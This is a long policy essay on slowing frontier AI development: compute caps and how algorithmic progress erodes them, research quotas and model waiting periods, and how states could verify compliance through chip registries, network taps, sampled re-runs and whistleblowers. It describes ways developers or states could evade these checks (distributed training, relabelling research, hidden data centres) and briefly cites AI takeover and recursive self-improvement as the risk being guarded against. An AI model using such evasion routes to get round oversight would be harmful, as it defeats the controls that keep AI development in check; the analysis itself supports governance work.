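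Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar regime. States would ban training above a threshold and move every large cluster into monitored data centres, but people could keep using existing models. He wants governments to prepare for this now, even if they don't yet want to restrain anyone, because the preparations are fairly cheap and the opportunity may not last.

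Critics of compute licensing say it would protect large companies from new competitors and tempt them to capture the regulator. Barriers to trade in compute could also slow growth in one of the most promising parts of the economy. A cap would also block a useful medical model along with a dangerous one if both needed the same compute. Barnett would allow larger runs for narrow and safe purposes, but inspectors would then have to find out what each run is for, which is much harder than counting chips.

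### Why a fixed threshold decays

A compute threshold limits capability only for a given quality of algorithms and data. As these improve, developers need less compute to build an equally capable model. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a cap that starts at 10^26 operations must fall to

10^26 / g^t

after t years to keep allowing the same capability. With g = 3, that is 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If the cap stays at 10^26 instead, developers can by then train a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10^26 operations.

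Estimates of g are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. It estimates how much capability increases with compute from families of Meta's Llama models, in which only the scale of training varies, and attributes the rest of the progress to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used, since Llama 2 implies 4-fold and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold.

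In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's personal best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes post-training (the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text), which earlier estimates largely missed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has yet needed to reach each capability level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that estimates differed by a factor of ten.

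The table shows how these rates would affect a cap of 10^26. The last column gives the time until someone with 100 H100s could match the original capability in a one-year run.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap needed after two years | Years until 100 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

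The higher rates probably apply to a developer who is catching up with an existing model. Such a developer can copy known methods and use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer pursuing a capability that no model yet has cannot distill it from a teacher, so a cap may hold back new capabilities for longer than it keeps existing ones scarce.

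A cap on computing power might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If runs stop growing, some of these gains should stop too. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the conclusions extend to 10^23. Better data would also keep improving models at any scale.

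These training figures are easy to confuse with a more widely quoted one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. That figure measures the price of running a finished model, and it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, of which only about 3-fold came from better algorithms. This 3-fold gain is also in running models, not training them, although *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it beside two similar estimates usually taken to describe training. A regulator who mistook the 13-fold figure for training efficiency would cut the cap to 5.9 × 10^23 after two years, about 19 times lower than a 3-fold yearly gain requires.

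There is pressure to raise the thresholds that trigger duties. The largest training runs have grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Some researchers have therefore proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. That makes sense if the aim is to supervise only the most advanced developers, but keeping a particular capability out of reach requires lowering the threshold.

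Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the cap whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. For example, if a new model matched the scores of a model trained with 10^26 operations while using a quarter of the compute, the panel could lower the cap to 2.5 × 10^25. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, though the AI Act sets no formula. The weakness of the proposal is that the panel would learn of a more efficient method only after someone had used it, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep such methods secret.

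Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need some limits on research that makes training more efficient, though he leaves their scope open. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track and interview them. This monitoring would fail if AI systems could do the research instead. In Tadepalli's model, automated research kept accelerating in 49% of simulations with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which might slow the process.

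### Capability that a training threshold can miss

The formula C = 6ND describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model. A regulator whose threshold counted only the first stage would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

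Regulators could count all the computing used, and California's law does add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. But the rule has to specify exactly which operations count. In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another 6. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on only one, the discarded attempts account for 18 of the 26 operations per parameter. A rule that counts only the learning step would miss 20 of the 26.

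Compute spent when a model answers is harder to regulate. A model can solve harder problems by reasoning for longer, and the extra reasoning doesn't count toward its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a count of chips understates how much AI work they can do. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. This is plausible for a single very hard problem, but much less so for a model that is dangerous even when it answers quickly.

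Such a model would be very hard to contain. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful could run it. The files of the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte, so no inspector could confirm that every copy had been deleted. Barnett and Sastry et al. therefore want rules to apply before training, and Barnett's regime depends on setting the cap low enough that nobody trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

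Developers can get around the rules on clusters through geographically distributed training, which splits one run among several sites, each too small to need monitoring. The American order of 2023 would not have covered this, because it defined a reportable cluster as one housed in a single data centre. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites during training. A skilled developer might disguise that traffic, so intelligence agencies might have to look for the sites.

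If this isn't enough, Barnett would lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring. That would extend monitoring to universities and smaller companies, but Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave small-scale compute alone, partly to protect privacy. The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner governments would have to choose between these approaches.

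## Slowing research with compute quotas and waiting periods

A cap on the size of training runs leaves companies free to speed up the research that makes each run more productive. Some newer proposals would slow that research directly. A compute quota limits the share of its chips a company may use to make AI more capable, while a waiting period delays the use of a newly trained model in building its successor. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version unless someone worked out a better one first.

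### Evidence that research is speeding up

The most direct evidence that such rules are needed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

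The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

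Rules aimed at recursive self-improvement make sense only if AI is causing the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

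Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

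### Recording what the chips are for

Enforcing a quota requires knowing how a company divides its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean describe a way to find this out, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. Both work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data and lists any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so an auditor can follow a chain of automated work. For customer use, the log records whether the conversation is later used for training.

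Because chips differ in speed, the company then converts all the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can greatly change the result. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 20,000 newer chips for research. Research takes 33% of its compute if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 50% if each counts as 5. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

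Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. A job counts as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Such research includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, training more capable models, and using AI inside the company to support any of these. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips and new racks it has not started using.

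The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error. Larsen and Dean also propose that it describe about 30 projects that it classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use. An independent auditor would check the whole disclosure.

Once these figures are available, a company can show that it is moving compute away from capability research, or a regulator can require it to. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an invented company.

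| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This company can keep earning money from all its hardware, unlike one that has to switch chips off. It now has 2.7 times as much compute for ordinary customer use, though it may have to cut prices to sell it all.

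### How much time a quota would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is the stage at which recursive self-improvement makes capability rise extremely fast. This cap is stricter than the 19% in their example.

The estimate depends on how much research slows when it has less compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which means that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute is a 4.3-fold reduction, so by this rule research would slow about 2.1-fold. A year of work would then take 25 months, a delay of 13 months.

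This agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate, but only if the intelligence explosion would otherwise begin about a year after the cap. If it would begin only six months after, the same cap would delay it by less than seven months. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers as early as May 2027, or later that year. A cap that starts a few months late would therefore lose much of its effect.

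Growth in the supply of chips also weakens a quota. If a company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's raw capacity, its capped research will have as much compute after a year and a half as it had before the cap. Research would still be slower than without a cap, but no longer slow by today's standards. A percentage cap also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, since about seven new ones allow one more for research. To hold research at a fixed level, a regulator would have to lower the percentage every year or cap the number of chip-hours.

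Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

Slowing research may not be the best use of a quota. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's main calibration, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. In Larsen and Dean's example, by contrast, most of the compute taken from research goes to customers. Gan's model limits how far a regulator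 may delay any capability, so his result does not rule out a benefit from a long slowdown. It does suggest that a quota should set a minimum for safety research as well as a maximum for capability research.

### What a waiting period adds

Amodei proposes a law that would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. According to Parekh, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during this time.

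Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January at the earliest. The company wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to better protect its model files and improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Let w be the length of the wait in days, and suppose research goes a times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so in w days they do work that would have taken w/a days with the new one. The delay for each generation of models is therefore

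w − w/a = w(1 − 1/a).

The table shows the total delay in days over six generations.

| Waiting period | Each model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Twice as fast | Old model contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 42 | 84 |
| 60 days | 60 | 180 | 360 |
| 90 days | 90 | 270 | 540 |

METR's estimates suggest that the 1.2 column is currently the most realistic. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI, that help speeds it up about 1.7-fold, as would three generations that each sped up research 1.2-fold. On that assumption, the 14-day wait delays Anthropic by only two or three days per model. The six-week postponement of pretraining causes a longer delay, unless research done in the meantime makes the eventual training run much more productive.

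A waiting period would slow research far more under full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human help. Suppose building each successor takes ten days and the older model has nothing useful to contribute. Six generations then take 60 days with no wait, 144 days with a 14-day wait and 600 days with a 90-day wait. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast would lose little by accepting such a rule, because they would expect it to cause hardly any delay. This is one of the arguments for a wait of about nine months in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026.

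A quota slows research as soon as the quota begins, while a waiting period has its largest effect once AI does most of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours quotas but considers a combination best.

Enforcing a waiting period requires nearly the same records as enforcing a quota. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, auditors would have to verify that no research job inside the company uses the restricted model, which means accounting for all the company's chips. They would also have to check that the company does not get the same help from outside, for example from a customer who uses the new model for AI research and passes on the results, or from a rival's latest model.

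SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would impose both rules from April 2027, though it does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see a serious loophole. The bill's limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Because training keeps getting more efficient, a new model just below that threshold could be better than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. The bill also requires no independent check of companies' compute reports until October 2028, a year and a half after the quota begins.

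### Safety research and relabelled work

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean propose counting such work as capability research under a quota, but useful safety projects would then have to compete for a small compute allowance. If the quota exempted this work instead, companies could use the exemption to keep making their models more capable.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal tries to avoid making this distinction. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, eventually perhaps 25%, and publish the code and results. A company could still use this compute for capability research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.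 The group would therefore start with about 5% and adjust the rules before raising the share.

Even legitimate safety research could weaken a strict quota. In the group's projection, customers get 70% of compute, safety research 25% and capability research 5%. The group assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute used for capability research would. This doubles the effective amount of capability research and, by the square-root rule, makes progress about 1.4 times as fast as the quota is meant to allow.

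A company could also relabel capability research as something else. The random sample of 30 projects gives some protection. If 5% of the compute in the sampled category goes to mislabelled capability research, a given report has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance is 45%. But the company writes the descriptions, so an auditor who can't inspect the code may not recognise the project as capability research.

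Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If this means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capability research, which is two-fifths more than allowed. They are especially worried about misclassification and the use of outside compute, since neither requires an explicit lie. For example, a manager close to the limit can resolve every doubtful case in the company's favour. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to state that they are not doing these things, in documents that carry legal liability for false statements.

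### What builds up during a delay

Under a quota, a company moves chips to other uses but keeps them. If a regulator lifted a 15% cap and the company went back to 64%, its research compute would rise 4.3-fold almost immediately. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last longer and leave far more unused capacity for a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. Within one country, a regulator could raise the cap in small steps, but only if it still has its authority at the end. A government that lifts the cap because it fears a foreign rival is unlikely to do so gradually.

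Ideas also accumulate if a rule delays training runs but lets research continue. The company builds up what Lifland calls a software overhang, a stock of better methods it has not yet used. The next approved run may then produce a sudden jump in capability, and rivals may steal the methods in the meantime. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining has this weakness because it delays one run without limiting the research that will go into it. A company could also prepare training data in advance. Larsen and Dean's quota would restrict both activities, since it counts experiments and data preparation as capability research.

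### Slowing down while others do not

Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes six more generations of AI before nobody can stop it, and no progress during the waits, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls both assumptions optimistic. The table above supports him, since at today's rate of AI assistance, the delay over six generations is closer to two weeks than three months.

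Amodei describes the trial as a small first step, and the 60 to 90 days as a rule for the whole industry. He points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even the six-week pretraining delay is a substantial concession. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

The competitive argument explains Anthropic's caution about long delays better than it explains the choice of 14 days. If each new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, even a 60-day wait would delay Anthropic by about ten days per generation, much less than the six weeks it has already given up. It therefore looks as if Anthropic would lose little time by voluntarily waiting longer now. As models improve, a long wait would delay it more, but would also do the most good. At that point a company would need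 to know that its rivals were waiting too, and verified disclosures could assure it of that without relying on their word.

The same difficulty arises in the rivalry with China, but there is no common regulator. Parrack argues that the United States could adopt a quota without falling behind, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, while its research lead is only a few months. It could match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary customers. A steadier pace may also avoid setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

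The compute advantage is less useful if China concentrates its chips in one project while American companies divide theirs, or if export controls fail. Parrack considers both possibilities. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A quota that only halves the speed of research would use up the lead more slowly than a stop. Better security would also help preserve the lead, since a country that can steal a new model soon after it is trained can catch up no matter how fast the leader was moving.

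## Checking compliance between parties that distrust each other

Verification means checking that a party keeps its commitments without taking its word. A regulator that doubts a company's compute reports can send in auditors and punish false statements, but it has no such power over a foreign state. Verification is hardest between rivals such as the United States and China, because each must consider that the other's government may be helping its companies cheat. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), American companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind all of them at once.

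In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they had to do so very soon. They assume strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected country. Much of the ideal technology does not exist yet, but they think physical access to data centres can often take its place.

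### Where the chips are and what they are doing

Inspectors could start locating chips immediately, because Scher and Thiergart's simplest method requires no new technology. Each government declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors visit them, count the chips for a registry and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Governments would have to let these inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

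Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which are hard to find. A registry would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample during that time.

Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by counting them or standing next to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to break a rule. A developer can lie about the work it declares, or declare it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It can also run undeclared work on chips the inspectors know about, or use chips they don't know about.

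An arrangement needs a check against each of these violations, because a cheat will choose the one least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch the first three violations 95% of the time but find hidden chips only 20% of the time, a cheat would hide chips, so the real detection rate is about 20%. A cheat could also combine several small violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each violation below the overall limit.

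### Following one training run

Suppose two states cap training runs at 5 × 10^25 operations. A company in one of them declares the 52-day run from the earlier example, which uses 20,000 H100s and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its declaration includes the model, code, training data, intermediate results and chip utilization figures.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could test this declaration. Each layer could cover all four violations if fully developed, so the arrangement could still work if one layer failed. They checked their findings in 18 interviews with experts but built none of the equipment.

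The first layer is security features inside the AI chips. The chips would load only approved software and sign a record of the code and data they used. This layer gives the most direct view of the run, but a flaw in the chip could make all of these records false, and neither state is likely to trust chips that the other designed or made.

Network taps, the second layer, are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Thousands of chips training one model exchange data constantly, and the verifier can compare this traffic with what the declared run should produce. Inspectors could add taps to existing data centres, but manufacturers would have to redesign some networking hardware before taps could cover all the traffic between chips. The verifier also can't use encrypted traffic without the key.

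The third layer combines physical sensors with re-running parts of the work. The verifier estimates how much computing took place from sensor readings of power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. If the company says its run took 60 days instead of 52 because the chips were working inefficiently, it could have spent the extra 3.8 million chip-hours, 13% of the total, on something else. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that seems needlessly slow, chips that draw more power than the work requires, and physical signals that don't match that work.

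Such estimates are imprecise. With a 5% error, about 2 × 10^24 undeclared operations could go undetected over those 60 days, well below the cap. With the same percentage error on a million H100s over a year, 6 × 10^26 could go undetected, twelve times the cap.

The verifier checks that the declared work is real by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers it trusts. It starts from a saved intermediate version of the model, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved version. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early system of this kind in 2023. In that design, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and developers keep enough information to show inspectors how training produced it. Inspectors also monitor chip sales so that nobody can accumulate a large number of untracked chips. Later researchers found that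 a developer might be able to fake a record that passes a simple re-run, so the verifier needs further tests of the code and data.

The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes let staff see some of their employer's claims in confidence and report false ones, perhaps anonymously or for a reward. In interviews, inspectors compare the accounts of different employees. National intelligence agencies look for evidence without asking permission. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protections as one of four routes to verification, with audits, software and hardware.

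The size of AI projects makes these methods more effective. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would is 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. AI systems that take over research will also reduce the number of people who need to know.

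| Layer | What it observes | How it can fail | What could still expose cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Code, data and results | Design flaws or tampering | Taps and sensors from another supplier, or engineers who know of the flaw |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | Encryption, or traffic the tap can't reach | Power readings and re-runs |
| Sensors and re-runs | Power, heat and whether results can be repeated | Small violations disappear in measurement error | Chip records or taps |
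| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Only a few loyal people know | Technical checks or foreign intelligence |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff lie convincingly | Technical checks or a whistleblower |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and informants | Counter-intelligence | Inspections and technical checks |

Each layer also makes the others harder to evade. To defeat the features inside its chips, a state might need engineers to design a flaw or technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of these people could become an informant.

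If a re-run of the declared training produces a different result, the company may have lied, but a stray particle may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) wants both states to agree beforehand on an investigation that reliably determines whether the cause was error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand more intrusive checks, have the cluster paused and finally impose partial penalties. If the company refuses to cooperate, the verifier can presume a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

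### How many samples are enough

Re-running everything would require a second set of data centres, so the verifier relies on samples. Let f be the fraction of computing that breaks the rules, and let the verifier check n slices of chip time, chosen independently and at random. Each slice has a chance of 1 − f of being innocent, and all n are innocent with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the violation is therefore

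1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 1% and n is 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For small f, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/f samples.

| Share of computing misused | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total amount of computing affects f, although it does not appear in the formula. A secret run the size of the one above takes 25 million chip-hours. That is 14% of what 20,000 H100s can do in a year, and the verifier needs 20 samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. With a million H100s, the same run is only 0.29% of the year's computing, and the verifier needs about 1,050 samples. Even if each sample took 1,000 chip-hours to re-run, this audit would use only about 0.01% of the year's computing.

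The slices that the verifier checks have to come from all the chip time at a site, as recorded by taps or by the chips themselves. If the verifier sampled only the jobs a company had declared, it would never see an undeclared one. The company also has to commit to its records before it learns which parts the verifier will check.

The formula assumes that a check always recognises misuse. If a check recognises it only half the time, the verifier needs 598 samples instead of 299. Speed also matters, because in the repeated game described earlier, restraint held only if cheating went undetected for no more than six periods. If the verifier checks 30 slices a month and 1% of computing is misused, it has a 16% chance of finding nothing in six months.

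False alarms accumulate in the same way. If one check in a thousand wrongly reports a violation, an honest party has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in an audit of 300 samples. With monthly audits, the chance rises to 97% over a year. A state that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Repeating each suspicious check removes most random errors, but a systematic software fault would produce the same false alarm.

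Cankaya argues that a verifier can deter cheating without making it impossible. A state that secretly breaks an agreement keeps the agreement's benefits only if it is never caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the loss only has to be slightly larger than the gain. At 20%, it has to be more than five times the gain.

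### Why hidden sites defeat the calculation

Sampling can detect a violation only if the violation is in the pool the verifier draws from. If a state does all its forbidden training at a site missing from the registry, f is zero at every listed site, so the chance of detection is zero however many samples the verifier takes.

Inspecting a random sample of chips can help if a registry lists them from the factory onward. Suppose a state has received a million chips and moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. This method can't detect smuggled chips, chips made before the registry began, or chips from an undeclared factory, because they are not in the registry.

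To find those, states need other kinds of evidence. Satellites can spot construction and waste heat, and suppliers' records may show who bought cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues treat both as supplements, because a state with good security can hide a data centre from them. But that state would still need builders, suppliers and operators, and it couldn't guarantee that they would all keep quiet. So detecting this violation, the hardest of the four to find, depends heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and nobody has measured how reliable they would be.

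### Enough transparency to trust, enough secrecy to be safe

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2019 that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though a deal would leave each of them better off. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the interwar arms competition and in the Cold War.

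The problem is acute for AI because a verifier checking a training run needs evidence about the model, code and data, which are the things a rival would most like to steal. A list of data centres could also be used to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues consider that risk smaller, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Computer scientists have partly worked out how a state can prove compliance without revealing its secret data. Lawfare explains that the state can run an agreed program on the data and give its rival only the result, along with proof that it used the right program and data. It is hard to do this on hardware that both sides trust.

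Cankaya's design tries to avoid needing a digital device that both sides trust. Network taps record what happens in the data centre and compute a hash of each record, a short code derived from its contents. The verifier receives only the signed hashes, and the records stay with their owner. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the owner must enter them into a sealed computing environment, where any altered record would fail to match its hash. Each state's own computers then repeat the recorded work, the results are compared, and only an answer in an agreed format leaves the environment.

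That answer can be very short. Three hundred "pass" or "fail" results contain 300 bits of information, while the file of a 400-billion-parameter model might contain 6.4 trillion. Even if the verifier secretly used every result to extract part of the model, it would get almost nothing. The taps are a greater worry, since a hostile state could hide spying equipment in them. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, and taking apart randomly chosen devices to inspect them.

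Two other methods would reduce the need for guards and sealed rooms. Confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer, runs an approved program in a protected part of the hardware. But its users have to trust the chip's maker, and it gives limited protection against someone who can physically attack the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang study how they might apply to training compute. These proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation they certify.

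A cruder method may protect secrets better. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires sending only a little text, but the slow connections would hinder training across groups, which requires exchanging large updates to the model. An update of 400 billion two-byte numbers would take more than nine days to send at one megabyte a second. A group of 128 H100s working alone could perform only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year. Developers are finding ways to train with much less communication, though, so the permitted speed would have to be far below what training across groups currently needs.

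The choice between these methods depends on what the states want to forbid. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the amount of training compute or the share of chips used for training, are enough to catch covert development. He wants evidence that identifies every use of a model, partly because states may also want to ban particular uses. That is reasonable for a broad treaty, but it risks exposing far more sensitive information to inspectors than checking a simple cap would. States that begin with limits on large training runs could use less intrusive checks, which would be easier to agree on.

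Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could harm people inside the countries that adopt it. Monitoring could concentrate information and power in a few hands, so they would exempt small-scale computing. They note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

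*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) reports on a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Two companies describe their progress in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

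Amodo's account contains no test results or costs, so it is evidence that the work has started, but not that the systems resist a determined cheat. The scale is also small. A rack usually holds at most a few dozen of these chips, while the training run above used 20,000.

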